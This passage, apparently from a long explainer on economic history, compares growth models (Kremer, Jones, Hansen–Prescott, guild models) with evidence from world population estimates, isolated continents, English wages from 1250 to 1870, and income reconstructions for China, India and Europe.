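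The authors treat China as clan-based and assume that Western Europe moved from families to guilds around 1250. They adjust the cost of training to reproduce the gap in productivity growth between the two regions. After 1500, that gap is 2.4 percent per generation in one set of historical estimates and 7.4 percent in another. The model can match either figure with fewer than 1.3 masters per apprentice. Apprenticeship could therefore have had a large enough effect, but the match does not show that it was the cause, because the authors chose the training cost to fit the gap.

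The favorable view of guilds is compatible with the hostile one, because a guild could spread skills better than a clan in 1400 and still obstruct machines in 1780. Desmet and colleagues accept that guilds trained people and had not always opposed innovation. Of 639 early English guilds with known rules, only 110 regulated their members' economic activity. The rest dealt with matters such as religious ceremonies and mutual aid.

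### Switching to a technology that does not need land

*Malthus to Solow* (Hansen and Prescott 2002) explains the takeoff without any link from population to ideas. In its model, goods can be produced with land, labor and capital, as in farming, or with only labor and capital, roughly as in a factory. Both methods improve at constant rates that the model takes as given.

At first the factory method is so unproductive that nobody uses it. Wages stay roughly constant because population growth absorbs the gains from better farming, so the cost of running a factory hardly changes while its output keeps rising. Eventually factories can cover their costs, and labor and capital move into them. A shortage of land then no longer holds back growth, and income per person begins to rise.

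Suppose a factory could initially cover only a tenth of its costs and its productivity improves by 1 percent a year. It would become profitable after about 230 years, whether the country has 10 million people or 300 million. If a ruler took half of the factory's output, it would take another 70 years. Institutions can therefore affect the date of the takeoff in Hansen and Prescott's model, but the model produces a takeoff without any change in institutions.

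The weakness of this account is that it assumes steady technological progress, which is much of what the other models are meant to explain. It shows how an economy can change abruptly while technology improves at a constant rate, but it does not explain why factory methods were more advanced in Britain than in China.

The models differ most clearly in what happens if a country's population doubles and nothing else changes.

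| Model | Type | Effect of doubling the population |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Multiplier | About 68 percent more new ideas a year |
| Chu, Peretto and coauthors | Threshold | Takeoff if the market passes the trigger, otherwise none |
| Desmet and colleagues | Threshold | No takeoff unless towns also compete for customers |
| de la Croix and colleagues | No scale effect on growth, but a threshold for adopting guilds | No change in growth unless guilds become worth adopting |
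| Hansen and Prescott | No scale effect | No change in how fast technology improves |

The models also differ on growth after the takeoff. In Jones's model, growth in income per person gradually fades to zero once population stops growing, although incomes become very high first. In Peretto's models and in Hansen and Prescott's, growth can continue with a constant population. Additional researchers, whether human or AI, would therefore matter more for long-run growth in Jones's model than in the others.

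## World population estimates and isolated continents

Kremer's model predicts that world population grows at a rate proportional to its size. He tested this prediction on population estimates that go back a million years. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another for roughly 10,000 years, to see whether the larger ones had developed better technology.

### A million years of growth rates

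Kremer collected 38 estimates of world population, from 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. These give growth rates for 37 intervals. He fitted a straight line predicting the growth rate in each interval from the population at its start. The slope, which estimates the k of his model, is 0.524 percentage points of growth a year per billion people, with a standard error of 0.026. The line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth. If technology had improved at a constant rate unrelated to population, the slope would have been zero.

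The table compares growth in some of these intervals with what a slope of 0.524 implies.

| Start of interval | Population (millions) | Actual growth (% a year) | Growth implied by the slope (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.139 | 0.026 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.089 |
| 200 | 190 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.249 | 0.223 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.575 | 0.472 |
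| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.015 | 1.582 |

The line fits the data well after 1500 but poorly in ancient times. Around 5000 BC population grew about thirteen times as fast as the slope implies, and between AD 200 and 400 it didn't grow at all. These errors barely affect the overall fit because ancient growth rates were so small. Most of the variation comes from the twelve intervals that begin in 1750 or later, so the 92 percent figure mainly reflects how well the line fits modern population growth. When Kremer gives longer intervals more weight, the slope hardly changes, but the line accounts for only 62 percent of the variation.

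Kremer replies that the trend is visible before the Industrial Revolution if the periods are long enough for wars and epidemics to average out. In his data, population grew by 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 and by 0.073 percent between AD 1 and 1600. He also tests whether the relationship changed in 1800. He finds no clear break in the full data, but he can find one if he ends the data at 1960, before population growth began to slow. His regression therefore does not rule out a phase change.

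The results for separate regions are mixed. Since 200 BC, the size of India's population accounts for 78 percent of the variation in its growth, compared with 55 percent for Europe and only 30 percent for China. China had 53 million people in AD 1 and 50 million in 800, so its population had no net growth over those eight centuries.

Early population growth accelerated unevenly in Kremer's table. World population rose from 50 million in 1000 BC to 170 million in AD 1. With population in millions, one divided by population fell from 1/50, or 0.0200, to 1/170, or 0.0059, a drop of 0.0141 in 1,000 years. On a hyperbola, it would keep falling at the same rate and reach zero after another 417 years, so population would become infinite around AD 418. The curve would already have reached 4 billion in AD 400, when Kremer's table has 190 million.

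Other pairs of dates give very different results. A hyperbola through the figures for 1000 and 1500 reaches infinity around 2328, and one through the figures for 1500 and 1900 reaches it around 2042. If population had followed a single hyperbola closely, all three dates would be the same. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death help explain why 2328 is so late, but a defender of the model also has to treat several centuries of weak growth after AD 1 as bad luck.

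### Where the early figures come from

All of this assumes that the early figures are roughly right. Kremer took his estimates for 10,000 BC to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones, who added up other authors' figures for individual regions. The estimates from 200 BC on rest mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. The earlier ones rest on thin archaeological and anthropological evidence. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) concludes that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier.

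For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer used the ecologist Edward Deevey's 1960 estimates. Deevey multiplied a plausible population density by the area people lived in. For 300,000 BC he assumed 0.012 people per square kilometer across 85 million square kilometers, which gives about 1 million people. Later estimates are not clearly better. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the economist David Roodman checked a 1984 calculation by Kenneth Weiss that put the population at half a million at some point between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Weiss's own density and area figures multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that his paper contained an error.

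Agreement between published series is also weaker evidence than it looks, because authors often copied or adjusted earlier figures. Roodman writes that the series rarely differ by more than 30 percent for the same date, but they differ by much more around AD 1, for which Kremer's appendix reproduces estimates of 133 million and 300 million. Roodman also uses uncertainty ranges of plus or minus 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for AD 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BC, from a database by Klein Goldewijk and colleagues.

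An error of this size in the AD 1 estimate is enough to remove the early acceleration. Kremer's figures imply that growth sped up from 0.037 percent a year before AD 1 to 0.061 percent between AD 1 and 1500. If we keep his 4 million people for 10,000 BC but use the higher series' 300 million for AD 1 and 510 million for 1500, growth instead slows from 0.043 to 0.035 percent.

Kremer argues that random errors make his result harder to find. If an estimate for some year is too low, growth in the following interval looks too fast, so a small population seems to go with rapid growth, the opposite of what he predicts. Historians might also have used their own theories to fill gaps in the record. Kremer thinks McEvedy and Jones pictured population rising after a major invention and then leveling off, which would also work against his result. These are good answers to the charge that the data are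 biased in his favor, but they don't help much if the figures contain too little information to distinguish one growth pattern from another.

Even very bad data can rule out constant growth throughout history. If world population had always grown by 0.5 percent a year, the 900 million people of 1800 would have descended from a population of two in about 2200 BC. Growth must have accelerated at some point. It is uncertain whether it did so gradually between the spread of farming and 1500, or only in one or two bursts.

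### One curve or separate eras

Garfinkel argues that growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thinks a one-time transition fits the evidence at least as well. He also examined archaeological datasets that he believes economists had not analyzed before, and reports that the best-grounded data are, if anything, slightly at odds with hyperbolic growth. He concludes that nobody knows much about growth rates before modern times.

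Part of the disagreement turns on what counts as hyperbolic. Garfinkel tests the claim that growth is proportional to the size of the economy. Roodman uses a more general formula for world output Y:

growth rate of Y = sYᴮ

The exponent B is 1 in Kremer's simple model and 0 in ordinary exponential growth. Roodman's preferred estimate, from world output since 10,000 BC, is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, doubling output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, compared with 100 percent in Kremer's simple model. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the second takes 68 and the third 47, and output becomes infinite after about 315 years. With B equal to 1, it would take 200 years. As in Kremer's more general equation, any exponent above zero makes growth accelerate, so evidence against strict proportionality is not enough to reject acceleration.

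The estimate of 0.55 for B still depends on the early population figures. To test how much, Roodman lowered all the past estimates in proportion to their uncertainty and then raised them in the same way, and B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. The result therefore changes little if the ancient estimates are all too low or all too high. Errors that differ from one date to the next could matter more, such as a figure for AD 1 that is too low when the figures before and after it are right.

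Replying to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the population figure for AD 1 is too uncertain to support the claim that growth accelerated before 1500. But he objected to the alternative of three exponential eras, one each for hunting, farming and industry. That model needs a growth rate for each era and dates for the changes between them. A model with more adjustable numbers will fit almost any data better, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano also thinks three exponentials fit badly after 1500, when the data are better. In Kremer's table, the growth rate rose from each interval to the next between 1650 and 1970, except in 1850–1875.

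His objection is persuasive about curve fitting, but people have reasons other than growth curves to distinguish hunting from farming or farming from factories. World totals can also make an abrupt change look gradual. If growth jumped in Britain and then in other countries one after another, the world's growth rate would rise smoothly for a century or more. Part of the rise after 1500 may also have come from American crops such as maize and potatoes, which let farmers on other continents feed more people.

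The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model of separate eras to estimates of world output over 2 million years. In the model's simplest form, the economy is a sum of parts that each grow at a constant rate, but total growth can still change abruptly. Suppose a new sector makes up 1 percent of the economy and doubles every 15 years, while everything else doubles every 900 years. Total growth is barely higher at first, but after about a century the new sector is as large as the rest and growth is dozens of times faster.

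Hanson's best fit has four exponential parts. The first is hunting, which doubled output every 230,000 years. Farming, with a doubling time of 860 years, overtook it around 4700 BC. A third part, with a doubling time of 58 years, dominated from 1730 until industry, with a doubling time of 15 years, took over in 1903. Hanson has trouble identifying the third part with any real activity and suspects that it only smooths the transition between farming and industry. The fit's average error is 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbola.

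The comparison favors separate eras less than those errors suggest, because four exponentials have eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three. The economist Brad De Long, who compiled the output data, also inferred early incomes from population growth, so the data come mostly from the population estimates discussed above.

Hanson preferred a version with three eras and adjustable transitions. In it, industry would overtake farming around 2020 and eventually double output every 6.3 years. Growth at the point of overtaking is the average of the farming and industrial rates, so output should have been doubling about every 13 years by then. According to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

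### How unusual the Industrial Revolution was

Roodman's own model keeps the single curve and adds chance. Kremer's regression treats the random part of growth as if it were added once, at the end of each interval. A plague early in a century would actually leave fewer people to grow from, and in a population–ideas model fewer inventors as well, for the rest of the century. Roodman therefore lets shocks arrive continuously and affect everything that follows:

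yearly change in Y = sY¹⁺ᴮ + δY + random shocks

The first term is output reinvested in people, equipment and ideas. The second is a constant rate of loss, since δ turns out to be negative. The typical size of the shocks rises with output. Running the equation many times from the same starting point produces many possible histories to compare with the real one.

Most of the observations since 10,000 BC fall near the middle of the range of simulated histories, but output during the Industrial Revolution was higher than expected. When Roodman fits the model only to data up to 1700, output as high as it was in 1820 has a probability of about 10 percent. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also high given what came before, and growth since 1960 has fallen further and further below what the model predicts. Independent shocks should not produce one long run of high results followed by another of low ones.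 Roodman acknowledges that the model leaves out much of what happened. The pattern is modest evidence for a change in the growth process itself, but it is far from conclusive, because a result with a 10 percent chance is not rare.

The model's estimate of how likely modern growth was also depends on which data it includes. The model implies a 98 percent chance that humanity never takes off if it is fitted to the full record and started in 1,000,000 BC, but takeoff is practically certain if it is fitted to the record since 10,000 BC and started then. Roodman prefers the shorter record because the development of language probably changed how people accumulated technology. He therefore accepts one phase change, tens of thousands of years before the one in dispute.

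### Regions cut off by rising seas

Kremer's second test depends much less on when growth changed. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges that had connected several parts of the world. Kremer assumes these regions began with similar technology and population density, so technology should have improved faster in the larger ones. The area of Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, comes from his text, and the other figures come from his table for about 1500.

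| Region | Area (million km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa) | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer ranks technology in the same order. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians came next and lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked several tools found on the Australian mainland, including the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of the first four regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24,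 or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds overstate the evidence because the five cases are not independent. Tasmania and Flinders Island were once part of the same landmass as Australia, and both mainly show what happens to very small groups. Tasmanians once made bone tools but later lost the skill. A group of a few thousand may fall behind because too few people remember a technique, even if inventors are just as common as elsewhere. Without the two islands, only three regions remain, and they would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

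A larger landmass also tends to have more plants and animals to domesticate, a wider range of climates and more neighboring societies to learn from or fight. Any of these advantages could produce the same ranking. The test counts most strongly against theories in which technology improves at the same pace in every society, regardless of size. It doesn't establish how much of the difference came from the number of inventors.

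Kremer also uses the model to predict population density in each region, but less successfully. For the model to match the Old World's density in 1500, population growth would have to rise by 3.35 percentage points per billion people, more than six times the slope in his regression. With that steeper slope, the model predicts 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure, though it correctly predicts almost no increase in Australia and Tasmania. Kremer suggests that the early population estimates may be too low and that land quality differed, but he accepts that the simple equation for invention may also be wrong.

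Britain is one of the argument's examples of a place held back by isolation. The sea separated it from the continent around 5500 BC, and it then fell behind until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC. This fits the view that the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can reach a place. But by 1750 Britain, China and India had all been part of the Old World for thousands of years, so comparing isolated regions can't explain why Britain industrialized before the other two.

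## English wages and population, 1250 to 1870

English wage and population records go back to the thirteenth century. Because England's population halved after 1300 and then recovered, historians can use these records to test whether the same number of people, three centuries apart, produced the same growth. World totals do not allow this test. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses the English records to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870.

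### Reading productivity from wages

Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity, because they also rise when workers become scarce. To separate the two, the authors use a labor demand curve, which gives the wage employers will pay for each number of workers. In its simplest form it is

w = φ − αl + a

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, l the logarithm of the number of workers, a the logarithm of productivity, and φ a constant. The slope α measures how fast wages fall as more people work the same land. In Kremer's model, α was the exponent on labor. A change in population moves the economy along the curve, while a rise in productivity shifts the curve up.

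Estimating the slope requires a change in population that had nothing to do with productivity, and the Black Death of 1348 provides one. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gives an estimated slope of 0.70. The comparison skips the 1350s because a law of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their level before the plague. At that slope, halving the workforce raises wages by 62 percent, and if the population doubles while wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62 percent.

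Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues cut the population in half and wages rose substantially. Both changes then reversed, and around 1630 England was back at almost exactly the population and wage of 1300. This implies that productivity had not grown, because growth would have raised the wage for the same number of workers. During the seventeenth century, wages started to rise relative to what workers had earned at the same population before, which means the curve relating wages to population was shifting.

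The calculation assumes that employers paid workers what their labor added to output. If they always paid 80 percent of it, the estimated growth would be the same. But if the share rose from 80 to 90 percent as workers became freer to change employers, wages would rise by 12.5 percent and the calculation would wrongly count this as productivity growth. The authors think any such change was too slow to matter much. Their measure of productivity includes the effects of institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation as well as inventions.

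### Zero, 2 and 5 percent a decade

In the preferred version, productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew by about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. These rates are slow by modern standards. Productivity takes 350 years to double at 2 percent a decade and about 140 years at 5 percent. The two simpler versions give faster growth after 1600, but they also show none before then.

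| Version of the model | Before 1600 (% a decade) | 1600 to about 1800 (% a decade) | From 1810 (% a decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labor only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| With capital and a population that responds to income | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Also with land becoming less important after 1760 (preferred) | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The starting date is less certain than it appears in the table. The model sets one change in average growth at 1810 and estimates the date of another between 1550 and 1800. In the simplest version, 1600 is the most likely decade, but the probability that growth began before 1640 is only 59 percent, and before 1680 it is 73 percent. The fuller versions give 1600 a higher probability. Because the model allows average growth to change only twice, it would represent a gradual acceleration as two steps, so its estimates can't show whether England went through a phase change.

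### Land's falling importance

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. With a slope of 0.70, that increase alone would have cut wages by 57 percent. Wages rose instead, and a model with a fixed slope can explain this only with very fast productivity growth. The preferred version explains it partly by production becoming less dependent on land, so that extra workers lowered wages less than before.

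The main reason was coal, which supplied energy without using much land. Coal use grew fast in England and Wales, according to figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley that Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce.

| Energy used (petajoules a year) | 1560 | 1700 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 7 | 84 | 409 | 1,689 |
| All other sources | 58 | 85 | 108 | 146 |

The paper uses rents to estimate how much less important land became. After 1760 labor and capital grew very rapidly, which would have made land far more valuable if production had still depended on it as heavily. But rents rose only modestly. It estimates that 10 percent more land would have raised output by about 5 percent before 1760, but by less than 3 percent in 1860.

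This choice largely determines how abrupt the Industrial Revolution looks. Productivity growth jumps from 3 to 16 percent a decade in 1810 if land keeps its old importance, but rises only from 2 to 5 percent if land becomes less important. The authors accept that the shift away from land could also count as productivity growth, and for a theory about ideas it probably should, since the steam engine was an idea. The lower figure therefore does not show that invention contributed little to industrial growth.

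The shift may also have begun before 1760. The model holds land's importance constant until then because earlier data on capital are lacking, but coal already supplied half of all energy in 1700, up from a tenth in 1560. Some of the estimated productivity growth after 1600 may be an early stage of the same change.

Population growth also helps explain why English wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 although productivity was rising. In the model, a fast-growing workforce on limited land is enough to hold wages down, whereas Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains from industry.

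Population responded to income very slowly. After a plague, it took between 115 and 356 years to recover half its losses, depending on whether the model lets the number of days worked per year vary. Because of this delay, which Kremer's simple version leaves out, even modest productivity growth could keep incomes high for centuries. In the version with varying days, productivity growth of 6 percent a decade would eventually have raised wages fourfold under preindustrial conditions. With land as unimportant as it was in 1860, the same growth would have raised them eighteenfold, even if population had kept responding to income as before.

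### The same population, with and without growth

England's productivity growth was close to zero around 1300 and began in earnest only around 1630. If the country's own population had determined its rate of invention, productivity should have grown equally fast in both periods. The difference is strong evidence against a population–ideas model that treats England as a closed economy.

The evidence is weaker if the relevant population is Europe's or the world's, since world population did not return to its level of 1300 in the way England's did. In Kremer's data, world population averaged about 390 million between 1200 and 1500 and roughly 700 million between 1600 and 1800. Combining his regression slope with the preferred English estimates gives productivity growth of about 1.1 percent a decade in the earlier period and 2 percent in the later one. The 2 percent figure matches the English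 estimate, while the 1.1 percent figure is close to the upper end of the 95 percent range for English growth before 1600, which runs from −1 to 1 percent a decade.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Kremer estimated his slope partly from population growth in those same centuries. The comparison also assumes that England's productivity grew at the same rate as the world's. Comparing English and Asian incomes can help test that assumption.

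Kremer's defenders can also reply that by 1630 people had three more centuries of ideas to build on. But English productivity in 1600 was about the same as in the late thirteenth century. If technological growth depends only on population and existing technology, and both were back at their old levels, growth should have been the same too. The reply therefore works only if the new ideas had not yet raised English output. Printing is a plausible example. It spread across Europe after 1450 and made books much cheaper, but its effects on production may have taken generations to appear.

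Kremer's theory could also still hold because growth before 1600 may have been positive but too slow to detect. His population data for 1200 to 1500, unlike his fitted slope, imply productivity growth of only 0.4 percent a decade, which Bouscasse and colleagues say is well within their margin of error. At that rate, English productivity would have risen by about 14 percent between 1300 and 1630, a gain that errors in medieval wage and population figures could easily hide. The English evidence therefore rules out substantial growth before 1600, but not the very slow growth that Kremer's theory requires.

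### Why other English series disagree

Bouscasse and colleagues use the economic historian Gregory Clark's wage series, but their productivity series rises by 95 percent between 1500 and 1850, while his shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Clark takes a weighted average of the changes in wages, rents and returns on capital, reasoning that if the same inputs produce more, their owners must receive more in total. This method requires good data on all three and on their weights.

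Bouscasse and colleagues trace the gap to several causes. Clark's 2010 series contained an error, which he later corrected, that lowered measured productivity by more than a fifth between the 1540s and 1550s. The two methods also weight wages, rents and capital differently. To calculate his weights, Clark assumed that throughout the period workers worked 300 days a year and 34 percent of the population was economically active. Medieval rents are also uncertain. They fall by 32 percent between 1250 and 1500 in Clark's 2010 series but rise by 45 percent in his 2016 series. Bouscasse and colleagues avoid early rent data, but they rely more heavily on their model as a result.

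Broadberry and his coauthors instead add up what the economy produced. For farming, they multiply the acreage of each crop by its yield (Broadberry 2022, *British Economic Growth and Development*). For industries such as tin and wool, they use tax and export records. Some of the series still depends on assumptions. The farm records have a gap between 1492 and 1553, so the authors estimate agricultural output for those years from prices and wages.

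In their series, output per person leveled off from about 1400 to 1650 and then grew again. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted trend lines to the series and found the following growth rates.

| Period | Trend growth of output per person (% a year) |
|---|---|
| Before 1663, apart from the jump after the Black Death | 0.03 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27 |
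| After 1822 | 1.03 |

They chose the dates of the breaks by eye, starting from the account by Broadberry and his coauthors, so the dates are not an independent finding. The Black Death appears as a single jump of 36 percent in output per person, which is compatible with zero productivity growth because the survivors had more land each. The later starting date is also compatible with productivity growth from 1600, because population growth in the early seventeenth century would have held back output per person, and population stagnated after 1650.

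*Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2018) dates the start of modern growth to the late sixteenth century. Earlier researchers had usually estimated annual incomes by multiplying day wages by 250, although nobody knew how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 payments to men who worked on annual contracts. Assuming that day laborers earned about as much in a year, they also estimated the length of the working year. For example, if an annual worker earned 600 pence and a day laborer earned 4 pence a day, the day laborer must have worked 150 days. By this method, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution.

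Much of the growth in annual income could therefore have come from people working more days rather than from better techniques. When Bouscasse and colleagues add these estimates of working days to their model, productivity growth still begins around 1600, but it is slightly faster than in the model without them, at 3 percent a decade until 1800 and 6 percent after 1810. More days of work on the same land should have lowered the daily wage, so productivity had to rise more to explain the wages employers actually paid.

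A weakness of the annual incomes is that they include an estimated value for the board and lodging many workers received. Humphries and Weisdorf value these at the cost of a fixed basket of food, clothing, fuel and rent, which made up more than three-quarters of estimated income just before 1600. They also use the basket's price to adjust for inflation, so the real value of board and lodging never changes and all the movement in real income comes from cash wages. They found that the basket's cost matched surviving records of what employers paid for workers' board fairly well, except in the 1560s and 1570s.

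All four series are consistent with some improvement between the late sixteenth and late seventeenth centuries. According to Crafts and Mills, even Clark sees slow growth in income per person from about 1600. The larger disagreement is over how much of the improvement lasted, and how much came from productivity rather than from people working longer or having more land per person.

### Causes that fit a start around 1600

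In the simplest version of the model, productivity rose by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680, before the Glorious Revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament. Productivity growth per decade was 3.2 percent before the Civil War began in the 1640s, 4.2 percent from 1640 to 1680, and 4.5 percent from 1680 to 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that the political changes of the seventeenth century may have helped growth continue but did not start it.

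They suggest several earlier developments instead:

- During the Reformation, Henry VIII confiscated and sold the land of the monasteries, and skilled Protestants later fled to England from persecution on the continent.
- Serfdom had collapsed after the Black Death, and by the sixteenth century many yeomen (independent farmers) had secure enough rights to their land to profit from improving it.
- Printing lowered the price of books and literacy spread, which may also have encouraged the belief that science could improve human life.
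- Overseas trade expanded, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670.

The authors also see some support for Karl Marx's view that economic change drove political change. In one version of this argument, Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then fought for secure property rights. Robert Allen's explanation fits as a later stage, because it depends on high wages, which seventeenth-century growth helped create.

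The date helps more in ruling out causes than in deciding which of the remaining ones mattered. Most of these developments overlapped, and the study does not measure how much each contributed. Some also lasted for centuries, so a starting date of 1550 or 1650 would fit them almost as well as 1600.

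## Incomes in China, India and Europe before 1850

Judging whether England's growth after 1600 was unusual requires comparison with other countries, so historians have also estimated incomes in China and India, partly to date the Great Divergence. Many now place it in the first half of the eighteenth century rather than around 1800. The date depends on which parts of China and Europe they compare, and on whether they define divergence as a gap in income or the start of lasting growth.

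### Reconstructing national income from land, harvests and taxes

For China, Broadberry and colleagues estimate output sector by sector from 980 to 1840, with gaps between dynasties. They calculate farm output, which was two-thirds of the total in 1840, by multiplying the area of cultivated land by the average yield. The area comes from official registers, which recorded tax units rather than actual fields, so later scholars have had to adjust it. Some of the yields are estimated by doubling rents, because tenants usually paid about half their crop.

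Tax and production records survive for iron, copper and salt, but estimates of Chinese output in other industries rely more on assumptions. Textile output is assumed to have grown in line with population, which fits the evidence on how much cloth people used, and food processing in line with farm output. Changes in estimated Chinese income per person therefore mostly reflect changes in farmland and yields, and any rise in weavers' productivity would not appear in the estimates.

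Comparing countries also requires a common currency. In 1840 output per person was 13 taels of silver in China and £27 in Britain. At the silver exchange rate of 3.2 taels to the pound, the Chinese figure was 15 percent of the British one. But food was cheaper in China, and the prices of seven goods suggest that £1 worth of British goods cost about 2 taels there. This raises China to 24 percent of the British level. Applying each country's own growth estimates backward from 1840 then gives the levels for earlier years.

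Where harvest records are too thin, historians use population, wages and food prices to estimate how much food people bought, and the size of towns to estimate most other output. The Italian figures below come from this method. All figures are in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices. Bare subsistence is about $400 a year.

| Year | China | India | Great Britain | Netherlands | Italy |
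|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1090 | 862 | – | 723 | – | – |
| 1400 | 991 | – | 1,045 | 958 | 1,570 |
| 1500 | 852 | – | 1,068 | 1,141 | 1,408 |
| 1600 | 859 | 682 | 1,077 | 1,825 | 1,224 |
| 1700 | 1,089 | 622 | 1,563 | 1,849 | 1,344 |
| 1750 | 749 | 573 | 1,710 | 1,877 | 1,446 |
| 1800 | 654 | 569 | 2,080 | 1,974 | 1,327 |
| 1850 | 600 | 556 | 2,997 | 2,397 | 1,306 |

*India and the great divergence* (Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, 2015) estimates Indian income at just over 60 percent of the British level in 1600, though an earlier version put it above 80 percent as late as 1650. Indian income then fell steadily for two centuries before leveling off in the nineteenth century.

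The Chinese figures for 1400 to 1600, under the Ming dynasty, are probably too high. Solar, in *China's GDP*, pointed out that the accounts implied an implausibly large government, at 35 percent of the economy in the early fifteenth century when measured in 1840 prices. Broadberry and colleagues found that their Ming spending data had included the royal household as well as soldiers and officials. Their 2021 corrections lowered estimated incomes by an average of 14 percent for the Ming period, but by only 2 percent for the years after 1690.

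Solar's corrections lower some income estimates by up to a third. He also questions whether Chinese income around 1700 was as high as it appears. If it wasn't, he thinks the divergence may date from the sixteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues attribute the peak to the collapse of the Ming in the 1640s. Population fell faster than the area of farmland, and the new Qing dynasty then added territory, so each person had more land for a time.

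### Whether Chinese income fell after 1700

Between 1700 and 1840 China's population tripled from 138 million to 412 million, while farm output rose by only 69 percent. The economist Thomas Rawski argued in 2025 that the data are too uncertain to show that income per person fell. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2026), in *Economic trends in Qing China*, reply that grain output per person fell, in their central estimate, from 1,240 jin (a jin is 1.1 pounds) in the first decade of the eighteenth century to 650 in the 1840s.

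They allow for errors of 5 percent in farmland, yields and population. If all of these errors exaggerated the decline, the true figures would be

1,240 × 0.95 × 0.95 / 1.05 = 1,066 jin

650 × 1.05 × 1.05 / 0.95 = 754 jin

and grain per person would still have fallen by 29 percent. To remove the decline entirely, all three series would need errors of about 11 percent at both dates, and all six errors would have to point the same way. Errors of that size are possible for farmland. The economist Dwight Perkins, who did much of the early work on these data, thought his own farmland figures could be off by about 10 percent in the mid-eighteenth century, although later scholars have improved them. But it is unlikely that all six errors exaggerated the decline.

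Other evidence mostly points to a decline too. Four of the five studies of life expectancy that Broadberry and colleagues list show it falling, and the exception covers the Qing nobility. Heights are less informative because the published series begin in 1810 or later. An unpublished study of about 9,000 people found little trend in height between 1660 and 1800.

### Welfare ratios

Robert Allen and his coauthors compared living standards by asking how many subsistence baskets a laborer's wage could buy. The basket contains the cheapest goods that would keep a person alive and healthy enough to work, and its contents vary with local diets. The welfare ratio is

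yearly earnings / yearly cost of subsistence for a family

where the family consists of the laborer, his wife and two or three children. If subsistence costs the family 10 taels a year and the man earns 17, the ratio is 1.7. At a ratio of 1, he can only just support them. The method needs no exchange rate, because each city's wages and prices are in the same currency.

The welfare ratio for unskilled men in Beijing, Canton and Suzhou or Shanghai fell by 41 percent, from 1.7 in 1738 to 1.0 in 1850. Broadberry and colleagues consider this very similar to the fall in their income series, but their series falls by only 27 percent between 1740 and 1840. Allen and his coauthors also found that eighteenth-century laborers in Chinese cities lived about as well as those in the poorer parts of Europe, but much worse than those in London or Amsterdam.

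The comparison is a limited measure of national income. Chinese wage records are patchy before the nineteenth century, and most people farmed rather than working for wages in a city. Converting a daily wage into yearly earnings also means assuming how many days people worked, which varied considerably in England. The method is most useful as a check on the national accounts, because it doesn't depend on estimates of farmland or total output.

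### The Yangtze Delta and England

In 2000 the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the most advanced parts of China were about as rich as the most advanced parts of Europe until around 1800. He belonged to the California School, whose members thought earlier historians had exaggerated Europe's lead. They objected to comparing a small, rich European country with the whole of China. In 1700 the Yangtze Delta alone had about 30 million people, compared with 6.2 million in Great Britain and 1.9 million in the Netherlands.

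Broadberry and colleagues base their estimates of incomes in the Delta on Li and van Zanden's *Before the Great Divergence*, which compares part of the region with the Netherlands. In the 1820s, income per person in that part was 54 percent of the Dutch level and about 75 percent above the Chinese average. Broadberry and colleagues apply the same 75 percent lead to the earlier figures for China to get the percentages below.

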